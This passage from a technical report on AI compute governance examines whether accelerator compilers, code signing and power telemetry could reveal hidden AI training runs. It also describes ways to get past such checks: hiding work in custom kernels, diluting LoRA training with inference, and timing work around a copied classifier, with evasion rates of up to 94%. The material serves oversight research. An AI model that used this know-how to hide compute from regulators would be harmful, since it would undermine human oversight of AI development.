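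### Writing a second compiler

Someone who wanted to avoid AWS's compiler altogether would need to know the chip's instructions, how each one is encoded in binary, and how to package the result as a NEFF. They would also need to schedule the instructions well enough for the chip to be worth using.

AWS publicly documents much of Trainium's instruction set. It publishes architecture guides for three generations of the chip, and NKI has a function for each instruction it supports. The coverage is incomplete, since AWS is still adding instructions to NKI. In April 2026 AWS released an experimental simulator that runs kernels on an ordinary processor, so an outsider can check what an instruction does without renting a Trainium chip.

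The binary encoding is the main secret. AWS has it in machine-readable form, which saves a great deal of work. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier*, a talk by an AWS scientist, describes a set of Trainium tools written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They include an assembler, which turns human-readable instructions into the chip's binary format, and a simulator that executes the binaries. The project has about 200,000 lines of code, not all of them written by hand. The team automatically generates the specifications and assembler mappings for hundreds of instructions from the hardware designers' source. Anyone who obtained that source, by licence or by theft, could generate an assembler in much the same way.

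Without it, an outsider would have to infer the encoding. They could write a kernel with one instruction, compile it and unpack the NEFF, then repeat with one argument changed and see which bits differ. Outsiders have built assemblers for NVIDIA GPUs in a similar way. This is much easier with NKI than on the TPU because an NKI programmer chooses the instruction directly, while a TPU programmer who starts from HLO has to guess which operations will produce it. The steps are repetitive and the answers are easy to check, so the work should suit AI agents.

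An assembler is still far from a good compiler. The AWS project's chain for translating structured programs into instructions is "very short right now", according to the talk's abstract, even though its developers have full access to the hardware team. Trainium has no automatic caches, so software must plan every movement of data between main memory and the small memories beside the arithmetic units. It must also keep four different engines busy at once. Even AWS finds this hard to get right. The October 2026 release notes for neuronx-cc list 14 fixes under "compiler bug", including a data race, silently truncated results, and a softmax that returned invalid numbers.

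A developer hiding a training run could use something much simpler than a general compiler. neuronx-cc must handle any customer's model on several generations of chips, while a secret run needs perhaps a few dozen operations for one model with fixed tensor shapes on one type of chip. The developer could write those operations by hand and accept some loss of speed. Communication between chips might be the hardest part, since a large run depends on it and errors there are difficult to trace.

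AI agents are reducing the work this kind of programming takes. In April 2026, AWS released open-source agents and skills that help AI coding assistants write NKI kernels (AWS, 2026). The agents translate PyTorch code or a plain-English description into a kernel, compile it on the chip, read the compiler's errors and try fixes until it works. They can also measure the kernel's speed and look for what slows it down. By August, AWS had added a skill that adapts whole models from Hugging Face, a public repository, to run on Trainium.

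Researchers have built agents for the same purpose. *AccelOpt*, from Stanford, AWS and the University of Toronto, is a self-improving system that makes existing Trainium kernels faster. The team chose Trainium partly because it is so unlike a GPU that programmers have little experience to draw on. *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* describes another tool for optimising NKI kernels.

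All these agents write kernels in NKI and rely on AWS's compilers to produce the machine code, so they haven't weakened AWS's position as the sole supplier of a back end. But their work shows that agents can learn to program an unfamiliar accelerator when they can compile and test each attempt. Agents building a rival back end would get the same kind of feedback, at least until AWS cut off access to the chips. For now, most people who wanted to hide a workload would find it easier to put it in an NKI kernel than to write a compiler.

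neuronx-cc is therefore mandatory in practice, like Google's compiler, but the protection around it is thinner. Nothing in AWS's public documents indicates that it is enforced.

### Other vendors

Several other companies sell AI accelerators with their own compilers. The table gives the general arrangement as of 2025. A blank cell means the answer is unclear, not that it is no.

| Accelerator | Who supplies the compiler | Where it runs | Can users write kernels? | Must executables be signed? |
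|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras wafer-scale engine | Cerebras | Customer's machine or the Cerebras cluster | Yes, in CSL | |
| Groq LPU | Groq | Customer's machine, for hardware the customer owns | | |
| Intel Gaudi | Intel | Host | Yes, in TPC-C, for the vector processors | |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei | Host or a separate development machine | Yes, in Ascend C | |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | Qualcomm | Host | Yes, as custom operators in C++ | |

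Vendors generally let the customer run the compiler, and most offer some way to write kernels, because customers with unusual models need one. Groq's cloud service is an exception, because its customers send prompts to models that Groq has already compiled and never submit a program for the chip. A vendor that sells only this kind of access can keep complete records of what it compiles, but this arrangement doesn't cover chips sold outright.

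The last column, which is empty, matters most for enforcement. Apple's Neural Engine, an accelerator in consumer devices, does have such a check. Its driver verifies a program's signature before any work reaches the chip, according to *Security and isolation*.

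## A chip whose programs are all compiled and signed by the vendor

The Apple Neural Engine is circuitry for matrix arithmetic alongside the CPU and GPU on Apple's chips. It arrived in iPhones in 2017 and in Macs in 2020, and it mostly runs the vision, speech and language models behind Apple's own features. On a Mac, a background service named `aned` compiles and signs every program for the engine, and macOS does not load any others. macOS therefore enforces the use of Apple's compiler, whereas the public evidence on TPUs and Trainium shows only that their compilers are mandatory in practice.

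Apple documents very little of this. The fullest account is *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a guide of roughly 300 pages based on decompiling Apple's software and testing M1 and M5 chips, with a chapter titled *Security and isolation*. Its *Appendix E. Provenance* separates what Apple documents (mainly how developers load a model and see where its operations are likely to run) from what Bryngelson reverse-engineered, which includes all the layers underneath. Bryngelson also decoded the compiler's settings for iPhone chips but tested no iPhone, so the findings below apply to Macs, though iPhones may well work the same way.

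### From Core ML to the engine

Developers normally reach the engine through Core ML, Apple's public framework for running models. Core ML divides a model's operations among the CPU, the GPU and the engine according to the resources it estimates they will need. A developer can request the engine but can't force Core ML to use it. Several layers lie between Core ML and the chip.

| Layer | What it does | Role in signing |
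|---|---|---|
| Core ML | Divides the model among the three processors | None |
| Espresso, a private runtime | Passes models on for compilation and queues the finished programs | None |
| `aned` and a compiler service | Compile each program and keep a copy | Signs the program |
| Kernel driver, part of macOS | Loads programs and sends jobs to the engine | Checks the signature |
| Firmware on the engine's controller | Schedules the work | Checks the program's structure only |
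| The engine itself | Does the arithmetic | None known |

An app passes its model to the compiler service in MIL, Apple's intermediate representation, much as JAX passes StableHLO to XLA. The service runs in its own sandbox, outside the app, so the app can't alter it. The app also can't open the engine directly. According to *27. Kernel driver and IOKit ABI*, another chapter of the guide, only two system programs have permission to open it, and every app has to go through them.

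Once a program is loaded, the app sends each job straight to the kernel driver. A log of training compute would therefore take its compilation records from `aned` and its run counts from the driver. `aned` already keeps compiled programs in a cache, indexed by a hash of their contents. The cache exists to save time, and macOS may delete entries when storage runs short, so it could be incomplete as a log.

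The driver makes three checks before it accepts a program. It verifies the signature over the program's bytes. It confirms that the file on disk is trusted and that the copy in memory came from that file, so nobody can swap in other code between the check and the load. It also compares the identity of the app with that of the program's owner, which stops one app from using another's program. To turn tpuproxy into a checkpoint, Google would have to add something like the first two checks, which a mass-market product already has.

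### No signature check in the firmware

On the M1, the chip does not check program signatures. The engine's controller runs its own small operating system, in which Bryngelson found no cryptography. This firmware checks that the parts of a program have valid sizes and types and don't overlap, but leaves it to the driver to determine who made the program. Apple does authenticate the firmware when the machine starts, so the arrangement on the chip is similar to the H100's, with signed firmware that runs programs without verifying their origin.

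Experience outside macOS supports this. The developer eiln published *Asahi Neural Engine*, a reverse-engineered Linux driver for the engine, with a library for running programs on it. Bryngelson (2026) notes in *ANEForge*, a paper on a Python package for the engine, that the tools accompanying the Linux driver convert programs that Apple's compiler produced on macOS. The engine runs these converted programs without Apple's kernel driver. A program from an independent compiler would be stronger evidence, since these all began as Apple's output. But conversion changes the file, so a signature over the original bytes would presumably no longer match.

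An owner who replaces macOS with Linux therefore removes the enforcement, but still needs Apple's compiler because the Linux tools depend on its output.

Tampering with macOS can weaken the check too. In 2020 and 2021, the tinygrad project ran single operations on the engine from macOS, but only after modifying a system security check to obtain a permission that Apple reserves for its own software.

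The M5 adds another barrier by running the engine's programs inside an isolated component that even the macOS kernel can reach only through a narrow channel. This component could be a more secure place for a signature check than an ordinary driver, although Bryngelson describes it as a way to isolate programs, not as a second check of their origin.

### Training on an engine offered for inference

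Core ML can run inference on Apple's Neural Engine. It can also fine-tune a model on the user's device, but only the forward pass can run on the engine, while the backward pass runs on the GPU or CPU. Apple's compiler has no gradient operations for the engine.

Three projects in 2026 trained models on the chip anyway, using programs compiled by Apple's software. This worked because the backward pass of a matrix multiplication is two more matrix multiplications (`xᵀg` and `gwᵀ` for `y = x @ w`), and there is no technical reason for a compiler that accepts the first to reject the others. A developer can write out the gradients as ordinary arithmetic and submit the result as if it were another model to run.

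Singh's *ANE Training* trained two language models on an M4 chip. The model with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) took 91 milliseconds per training step, and the one with 596 million took 412 milliseconds. Training ran at about 5–9% of the engine's peak speed, and many smaller operations ran on the CPU. Singh describes the project as weekend research, built with help from Claude, that does not replace GPUs for anything beyond small research models.

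Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, built on Singh's findings and trained a 110-million-parameter transformer (the usual design for language models) on a collection of simple children's stories. A Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip completed 1,000 steps in 22 minutes. The model's loss fell from 12.3 to either 8.9 or 9.6 (the paper gives both figures). Kumaresan says this is too little training to produce a useful language model. The achievement was that the run stayed stable, whereas an earlier attempt by others had broken down numerically at the second step.

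In both projects, the engine computed `gwᵀ`, while the CPU computed `xᵀg` and updated the weights, so a search of the engine's programs would have found no weight update.

ANEForge runs the forward pass, backward pass and weight update all on the engine. Bryngelson used it to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for a PyTorch model with the same layers. In a separate test for the guide, a network that reads handwritten digits reached 90.8% accuracy on an M1 and 90.7% on an M5.

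Bryngelson also tried all 166 operators in MIL, and 116 compiled and ran on the engine. The failures that the guide explains are technical. Three-dimensional convolution, for example, fails because the compiler can't translate it for the engine. Neither work reports that a program was refused because it was for training.

### One training run, 72 compilations or 72,000

Orion also shows that the number of compilations can be a poor measure of the amount of training. Apple's compiler normally builds a model's weights into the program, while XLA usually lets them be supplied later. Training changes the weights at every step, so Orion's first version recompiled 72 programs each time. Recompiling took 4.2 seconds per step, more than four-fifths of the step's total time, and 1,000 steps required about 72,000 compilations.

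The second version compiled the 72 programs once and then replaced the weights inside them without calling the compiler again. A compiler log would contain 72,000 entries for the first version and 72 for the second, for the same number of training steps. Singh's faster version and ANEForge avoid recompilation by supplying the weights as ordinary inputs instead.

On this engine, a signature can show that Apple's compiler made the program, but the user can change the weights afterwards. This is a problem for any licence that covers only particular model weights, an idea that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* discusses.

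### Where a restriction has to sit

None of the three projects had to defeat the signature check to train a model. Bryngelson states that, for ANEForge, `aned` produced and signed every program, macOS's protections stayed on, and the jobs appeared in the system log as coming from a third-party app. `aned` signs any program its compiler can translate, so its signature proves where a program came from without implying approval of what the program does.

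The restriction to inference came from Core ML and from Apple's choice of which operations to supply. It didn't bind software that used the layers below Core ML, because the compiler didn't enforce it. A regulator who wanted to restrict some chips to inference would have the same problem if PyTorch or JAX enforced the restriction but the compiler underneath accepted any valid graph.

A rule inside the compiler might still work. Apple has not presented inference-only use as a security rule, and it lets developers train models on the GPU next to the engine. It also hasn't made much effort to close the gap, and ANEForge's full set of compatibility tests passed on both macOS 26.5 and 26.6.2. Apple is stricter about distribution. It doesn't allow software that uses its private frameworks into the App Store, which keeps such programs away from most customers but doesn't affect a researcher with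 a Mac.

Apple placed another restriction lower down, and it held up better. The engine has counters that record the cycles, stalls and data traffic of each part of a program. `aned` switches them off for third-party apps, and the ordinary compiler leaves out a section of the program that the driver needs to store the results. When Bryngelson forced the counters on, the program no longer loaded. This was one researcher's attempt to use a minor feature, but the restriction worked on software that had already bypassed Core ML.

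This restriction was also much easier to apply than a ban on training would be. Apple can omit a feature from every program it compiles for outsiders, while enforcing a ban on training would require distinguishing permitted from forbidden uses of the same multiplication.

These projects have hardly tested the signature check. Singh, Kumaresan and Bryngelson had no reason to attack it while `aned` compiled the programs they wanted. If `aned` started rejecting training programs, some people would presumably try to get their own code signed or loaded, and whether they succeeded would be better evidence of how secure the check is than anything available now.

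### Signing at scale

Apple's system shows that a vendor can compile and sign every accelerator program on a very large number of machines without most users noticing, even if only the Macs work as Bryngelson describes. There are more than 2.5 billion active Apple devices, and nearly every iPhone and iPad among them has the engine.

Compiling and checking programs adds little overhead because it happens rarely. Kumaresan found that compiling the 24 programs for a small language model took about one second, after which the Mac could reuse them. The driver checks a program when it loads, rather than each time it runs. Signing takes place on the device, so Apple doesn't need servers to receive every customer's model, and customers don't have to reveal their models to Apple. However, this leaves regulators without a central record.

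A compulsory service can also become a single point of failure. On the M1, Bryngelson found that a rapid series of compiler crashes could delay an unrelated program for several minutes when it would normally compile in 120 milliseconds. Compiler bugs are also harder to avoid, because programmers can't try another compiler as they could on a GPU. ANEForge's random tests found six cases in which Apple's software accepted a program and compiled it incorrectly, and ANEForge had to rewrite the affected operations until Apple's compiler handled them correctly. Either problem would matter more to a cloud customer with thousands of chips waiting than to a laptop owner.

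### From a laptop to a data center

The training runs on the engine were tiny. Orion's reported speed and step time imply that its 1,000 steps used about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 18 billion times that total. One Mac working at the same pace would take roughly 760,000 years to reach it, so Apple has had no reason to guard against a frontier training run on this chip.

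The engine also lacks the connections between chips that a large training run needs. Such a run may use thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange gradients. Apple's compiler contains code for combining results across several chips, but Bryngelson found that code disabled for all 28 chip designs the compiler supports. The Apple case therefore offers no experience with rules based on the number of connected chips or the traffic between them.

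Programs for the engine are also simpler to inspect. Apple provides no kernel language for it, so developers can't hide part of a model in their own code, as they can with Pallas or NKI. The compiler fixes the order of operations and the length of any loop in advance, so an inspector could calculate the operation count of one execution from the program alone. On Trainium, on-chip loops can make that impossible. Data-center customers would lose a good deal of speed and flexibility if their chips had the same limits.

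The largest difference is who controls the host. Apple's check works because most people keep macOS on their Macs and don't want to modify it. A company that runs its own data center chooses the operating system and can employ engineers to rewrite the drivers. Customers who rent TPUs already have root access to the host's virtual machine.

A cloud provider could avoid this by running its equivalents of `aned` and the kernel driver outside the customer's virtual machine, much as Google did before 2021. For chips sold outright, the signature check would have to move into the chip's own authenticated firmware, which Apple did not do on the M1.

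## What a compiler's record reveals about a workload

A valid signature on a program identifies its compiler, but to judge the program, an inspector also needs a record of what it computes. The most readable record XLA produces is the HLO graph before optimisation, which Toulme saved by setting an environment variable. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* describes command-line tools that compile or run a saved graph, so an inspector could repeat a compilation later on a trusted machine. OpenXLA's *HLO Passes* distinguishes passes, which change the graph, from analyses, which only read it. An inspection routine could be written as an analysis so that it doesn't change the customer's program.

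### What the graph contains

The header of the graph from Toulme's small TPU program lists its inputs and its output. Without the details of memory layout, it comes to this:

```
(f32[16,64], f32[64,64], f32[64,32]) -> f32[16,32]
```

The program takes three arrays of 32-bit numbers and returns one. The graph also includes the input names (`x`, `w1` and `w2`). The source reference for the first multiplication, line 35 of `/home/ptoulme/tpu.py`, reveals the user's account name and the file name.

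A program for many chips also specifies how they communicate. The graph has named operations, called collectives, for steps such as combining gradients across chips or gathering pieces of a weight table. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* can break down the time that TPUs spend on a collective by replica group, the set of chips that exchange data. From this breakdown and the device count in the header, an inspector can tell how large the job is and roughly how the developer has divided it.

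The graph a compiler receives normally doesn't include the values of the weights or the data, so it reveals little about the program's purpose. The graph for training a language model on cooking recipes can be identical to the graph for training it on virology papers. It also doesn't show how often anyone will run the program.

The record may still be commercially sensitive, because the tensor shapes reveal the number of layers and their widths, which many companies keep secret. A log that stored only hashes and operation counts would expose less, but the inspector couldn't search old entries for something new.

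### Counting the arithmetic

Toulme's first multiplication takes 2 × 16 × 64 × 64 = 131,072 FLOP. The second multiplies a 16 by 64 array by a 64 by 32 array, which takes 2 × 16 × 64 × 32 = 65,536 FLOP. If each square, sum, division and exponential in between counts as one FLOP, together they add about 8,200, or 4% of the total.

Larger models usually spend an even smaller share on these minor operations. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) compares the compute used by several machine-learning methods and reports that elementwise operations account for less than 2% of the FLOP in all of them except one type of small model, where they reach about 9%. An inspector who counted only the matrix multiplications would rarely underestimate the total FLOP by much.

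A quicker way to count FLOP is to allow two per weight for each row of input. Toulme's two weight tables hold 6,144 weights in total and the input has 16 rows, which gives 2 × 6,144 × 16 = 196,608 FLOP, exactly the sum of the counts for the two multiplications. In a language model, each row corresponds to a token (a word or part of a word), so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. The backward pass takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 in total. *LoopMTP* (2026), a paper on language models that reuse their layers, also counts two FLOP per multiply-and-add and assumes a training step takes three times the FLOP of a forward pass.

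Take a training step for a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, on a batch of 16 million tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) = 3.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This figure leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. An inspector could calculate that part from the shapes in the graph and add it. The figure also leaves out rematerialisation, a common technique that saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. If developers recompute the entire forward pass, the step takes about 5.12 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a third more. OpenXLA's tool uses compiler metadata to label the repeated operations, so a log could give totals with and without them, and a law would have to specify which total to use.

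The compiler's time estimates are a poorer guide to the workload. For Toulme's program, it predicted 2,248 cycles for the kernel that contains the first multiplication and 2,120 for one that does just 48 operations on 16 numbers, presumably because fixed overheads account for most of both estimates. The GPU version of XLA also predicts running times, and *Cost Models in XLA GPU* shows that these mostly track the measured times, with outliers generally within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for the compiler to choose which operations to fuse, which is what it uses the predictions for. Applying a legal threshold in FLOP doesn't require predicting time, and the FLOP in an ordinary matrix multiplication can be calculated directly from its shapes.

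### One compilation, 260,000 runs

The example model uses 3.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step, so it reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 260,000 steps, or 4.2 trillion tokens. If it trains on 8,192 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a step takes about 12 seconds and the whole run takes about five weeks.

The compiler may do all its work in the first few minutes of a run. According to Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit*, later calls to a function with matching shapes and number types reuse the cached executable. The compile log would have the same single entry, covering 1/260,000 of the threshold, whether the developer finished the run or stopped after ten steps.

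The run counter that such a log needs can be simple. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* describes one that its researchers built for their own records. The counter calculates the FLOP in each compiled function and adds that number to a total every time the program calls the function. It multiplies the FLOP in a loop's body by the number of repetitions, and if a program can take either of two branches, it counts the one with more FLOP. A regulator could adopt much the same rules.

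XLA's profiling software already counts how many times each operation ran (the "Occurrences" column in OpenXLA's table of operations) and calculates speed by dividing the compiler's FLOP count by the measured time. But it does this only during a profiling session, which the user starts and stops. A permanent counter would have to be in the driver, the firmware or the chip. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has hardware counters for FLOP and instructions, but considers them weak against a determined adversary because firmware interfaces expose them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

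A run counter alone also can't show which model each run trained. Because the weights arrive as inputs, 260,000 runs of one executable could mean one very large training run or 260 experiments of 1,000 steps each. This matters because the European threshold applies to each model separately. The runtime could follow the weights between steps, since each step's output becomes an input to the next. But if the developer saved the model and reloaded it later, the runtime couldn't connect the steps before and after the save unless it also recorded a hash of the saved file.

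### Loops and custom kernels

XLA counts operations with its `HloCostAnalysis` component, which goes through the graph and adds up the computation each operation requires. This is simple for a plain list of multiplications but harder for programs with loops, which are common in practice.

JAX's `scan` function is a common way to write a model with many identical layers. JAX turns a `scan` into a single `while` operation, whereas it writes out an ordinary Python loop in full. A model with 100 layers may therefore appear in the graph as 100 copies of a layer or as one copy inside a loop. If the cost analysis counted the loop body only once, it would report about 1% of the true FLOP count, and a run that reached 10²⁵ FLOP would look like one of 10²³. This could happen without any intent to hide computation, because programmers use `scan` to shorten compilation.

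The description by thomasjoerg doesn't cover loops or custom calls, so anyone relying on XLA's estimate should test it on both. For loops, they could compile the same `scan` with 10 and with 100 repetitions and see whether the estimate rises tenfold. If it doesn't, the inspector can multiply by the number of repetitions separately when the graph fixes that number. Other loops, including some on Trainium, have no fixed length, and no method can work out the length of every such loop in advance.

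A developer can also put many training steps inside one loop. With 1,000 steps per run, the example model would need only about 260 runs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips would have to hold 16 billion tokens at the start of each run, but at four bytes per token these would take up only 64 gigabytes, or about 8 megabytes per chip. Estimating total compute therefore requires both the run counter and the loop count.

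A compiler's record is less reliable for custom kernels, because the programmer supplies the evidence. In Pallas, JAX lets programmers attach a name, a cost estimate and a note to each kernel, but requires none of them. A programmer may carelessly omit the estimate or can deliberately understate it, for example by declaring ten FLOP for a kernel that performs a trillion. The kernel's grid, also optional, determines how many times its code runs in each call, but an inspector would still have to read the code to know how much work each run does.

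XLA's general mechanism for custom calls gives an inspector even less information, because XLA receives only a description of the external operation when it compiles. The program registers the implementation when it runs. A log could list a call named `layer_norm` while the code behind that name trained a model. To detect the mismatch, the checkpoint would also have to hash the registered code.

Hardware counters could catch some false declarations. OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide* says that custom calls typically remain "black boxes" in ordinary profiling, and describes a newer tool that samples a TPU's counters as often as every microsecond or whenever a custom call runs. Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) describes using it to find stalls and memory congestion that compile-time cost models miss. An inspector would find the counters on the chip's compute units more useful. If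 a kernel declared ten FLOP but kept the matrix unit busy for a second, the inspector would have reason to doubt the declaration. Users currently choose whether to turn the sampling on, so a regulator would need someone else to control that setting.

### Signs of training

Some of the evidence that a program trains a model is in its list of inputs and outputs. Toulme's program takes two weight tables and returns neither of them, as one would expect of inference. A training version might look like this, with an extra input for the correct answers:

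```
(f32[16,64], f32[64,64], f32[64,32], f32[16,32])
     -> (f32[], f32[64,64], f32[64,32])
```

The program now returns the error, which is a single number, and two tables with the same shapes as the weights, which are probably the updated weights. Common optimisers (the rules for changing weights) leave a stronger pattern. Adam, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight, so each weight table comes with two more tables of the same shape, and the program takes in all three and returns updated versions.

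The other signs of training in the graph are the gradient multiplications and the weight update. In a run on many chips, collective operations that sum gradients between these two stages would be further evidence of training.

Legitimate programs can have the same features, so none of this is proof. Language-model inference programs also take in a large array and return it changed, because they cache intermediate results for earlier tokens. Researchers compute gradients to find which part of an image a model responded to, and engineers use them to optimise a wing's shape. A physics simulation may have forward and backward passes without using a neural network.

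A developer could also remove most of these signs. They could split the forward pass, the backward pass and the update into three programs. They could return the gradients under a harmless name and update the weights on the host's CPU, much as two of the projects on Apple's engine did, or put the whole update in a custom kernel. An inspector would have to examine a customer's programs together, including how data moves between them, and could still miss work done on the host.

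Some training methods need no backward pass. They change the weights slightly at random, run the model forward to see whether the result improves, and keep the better direction. This is usually inefficient for large models, but each program looks like inference apart from the small changes to the weights. Reinforcement learning is a more practical difficulty. The model generates many attempts at a task before each update, so much of the computation in a training run can be genuine inference. A rule would have to specify whether those FLOP count towards the threshold, because the graph doesn't determine this.

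### Evidence from the running chip

Monitoring a job while it runs avoids some of these problems. Training tends to draw power in a different pattern from inference, whatever the programmer calls the operations. In 2022, Weiss and colleagues used a classifier to identify workloads on an MIT supercomputer with about 95% accuracy. In April 2026, Ansari cited a 95% result from the same data and cautioned that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them.

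*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic to and from the host. It samples each one once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the workload. The measurements don't include the program, the weights or the data.

The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the job as something else. Their software summarised each 30-second window as 166 numbers and gave these to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The first stage decided whether the job was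 machine learning, and the second decided whether it was training. The second stage did not use absolute levels of power and memory, so that it wouldn't just learn how particular models behave on particular chips.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on the pooled data, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. At that rate, a GPU that does nothing but inference would raise about 88 false alarms a day, out of 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. A regulator could combine many windows before acting, and could raise the classifier's threshold, though the classifier would then miss more training.

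In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. A GPU's owner can fake its telemetry by replacing the software that reports it, but faking the current requires making the chip do different work. However, the inspector needs physical access to the machine.

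The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 other workloads. A two-stage random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. Memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does, so the chip's power dips briefly during it.

### Results under deliberate disguise

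Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and defence, inventing disguises, retraining the classifier on them and then looking for new weaknesses. In the most useful test, they left one family of disguises out of the training data and checked whether the classifier could still detect it. The table shows some of the results.

| Disguise | Detected by the original classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
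|---|---|---|
| Keep the GPU at low utilisation | 11% | 59.1% |
| Hold utilisation at a target with a feedback controller | 0% | 80.4% |
| Alternate training with other work | 34–36% | 100% |
| Mix training with 2 to 20 times as much inference | 52–60% | 87.3% |
| Mix in full-model training, with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 87.4% |
| Mix in LoRA training, with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 42.6% |
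| Spread disguised training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |

The average over all 20 families was 92.2%. For the most dangerous attacks, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader a copy of the classifier. One program ran the copy as it worked, trained only while the estimated probability of training stayed below 30%, and switched to another task when it rose. Such methods evaded the fourth-round classifier up to 94% of the time. The classifier caught all of them once it had examples of the same trick, but a regulator encountering a trick for the first time would not have those examples.

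The worst result involved LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Its updates are brief, and a developer can scatter them through long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp also found LoRA hard to detect. They recorded 680 runs disguised using four methods and tested a classifier on each method without having shown it that method before. It caught at least 99% of the training for three methods, but only 48–88% for LoRA diluted with inference, depending on the model.

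They then raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during a weight update. However, they designed the rule after seeing how LoRA had gone undetected, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would detect an unfamiliar disguise.

Disguising training also cut its speed by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, compared with ordinary training of the full model. Rahman and Tajdari argue that some overhead is unavoidable, because training takes about three times the computation, and so about three times the energy, of inference on the same number of tokens. LoRA is poorly suited to secretly training a frontier model from scratch anyway, because it changes so little of the model. It is a more serious problem for a rule against fine-tuning, such as one that bars users from removing a model's safeguards.

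The results for machines with several GPUs look excellent, but the largest had eight, and a frontier run may use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high detection rates partly to distinctive traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs. None of their nine measurements records NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected it indirectly, perhaps through pauses in activity. In HLO, the same traffic appears as named collective operations, with their sizes and lists of participating chips.

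Neither study included TPUs or Trainium. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, and Rahman and Tajdari tested only disguises written in PyTorch, without custom GPU kernels. The telemetry study also assumes that nobody can forge the readings. If the GPU's owner were the suspect, preventing forgery would require protected hardware.

### Reading the executable instead of the graph

Inspectors may not always have the HLO that an executable was compiled from. The executable may predate the checkpoint, or inspectors may suspect that the developer submitted a different graph. In either case, they would want to recover the model from the machine code.

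Security researchers have recovered neural networks from compiled programs for ordinary processors. In 2022, Wu, Kim and colleagues published DnD, a decompiler that recovers a network's operations and the connections between them from binaries for several processor types. In 2023, Liu, Yuan and colleagues published BTD, a decompiler for x86 processors. It identifies operations with a learned model, runs the program to see how they connect, then works out shapes and weights through symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns instead of numbers. The recovered models were nearly identical to the originals.

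So compilation doesn't necessarily destroy the structure an inspector needs. But these tools worked on inference programs from a few known compilers, whose output follows regular patterns. A training program would be bigger and more varied, and a developer who expected an inspection could hand-write machine code that breaks the patterns. A TPU executable also usually doesn't contain the weights, so an inspector couldn't recover them from it.

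For accelerators, the vendor has a large advantage over outsiders because it knows the instruction format. OpenXLA describes a profiling feature that links TPU instruction bundles to the lower-level compiler instructions they came from. In many cases, the vendor could also avoid decompilation by recompiling the submitted HLO and comparing the result with the executable. This would require the same compiler version and settings, and the record would also have to include any choices the compiler made by timing alternatives on the chip.

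Physical measurements can also reveal a neural network's structure. Rahman and Tajdari cite Maia and colleagues, who in 2022 reconstructed the layout of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. An inspector could use a similar method to check whether the layers running on the chip resemble those in the compiler's record.

### Compiler records and telemetry together

The two kinds of evidence have different gaps. The classifiers missed diluted LoRA because it takes up so little of the chip's time. A compiler still has to process the program that computes the LoRA gradients, and a search of the program's graph would find it just as easily whether it ran once an hour or continuously. With a run counter, the inspector could also see the dilution directly, as perhaps 20 runs of an inference program for each run of a training program.

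Telemetry covers programs that never entered the log, such as an old executable or one from another compiler, and it may expose work inside an opaque kernel. An inspector could check the log against it. If the log contains only inference programs, whose runs account for 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, but the chip's energy use suggests three times that, the log is incomplete. The example training run should also be visible in telemetry as a repeating cycle of about 12 seconds, with a dip in power near the end of each cycle.

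Such comparisons would have to use more than simple ratios such as arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP per byte moved to or from memory, which a compiler can estimate before the program runs. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 had intensities within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt, for example, can have almost the same intensity as a training step. The full graph can distinguish the two because it shows whether there is a backward pass, at least when that pass isn't inside a custom kernel.

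Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp gave their classifiers compiler records, so their results don't measure how much combining those records with telemetry would help. An experiment could run their disguised workloads through XLA, save the graphs and run counts, and compare detection using telemetry alone, the record alone, and both. It should include training code inside custom kernels, which would be the hardest case for the compiler record and which the telemetry study didn't test.

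## Limits from theory: reading programs and trusting compilers

Better tools could close some of the gaps in a compiler's record, such as loops that the cost analysis miscounts. No tool can close all of them, because a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 limits what one program can determine about another. An inspector also needs a reason to trust the compiler that produces the record, a separate problem with its own literature.

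### Rice's theorem

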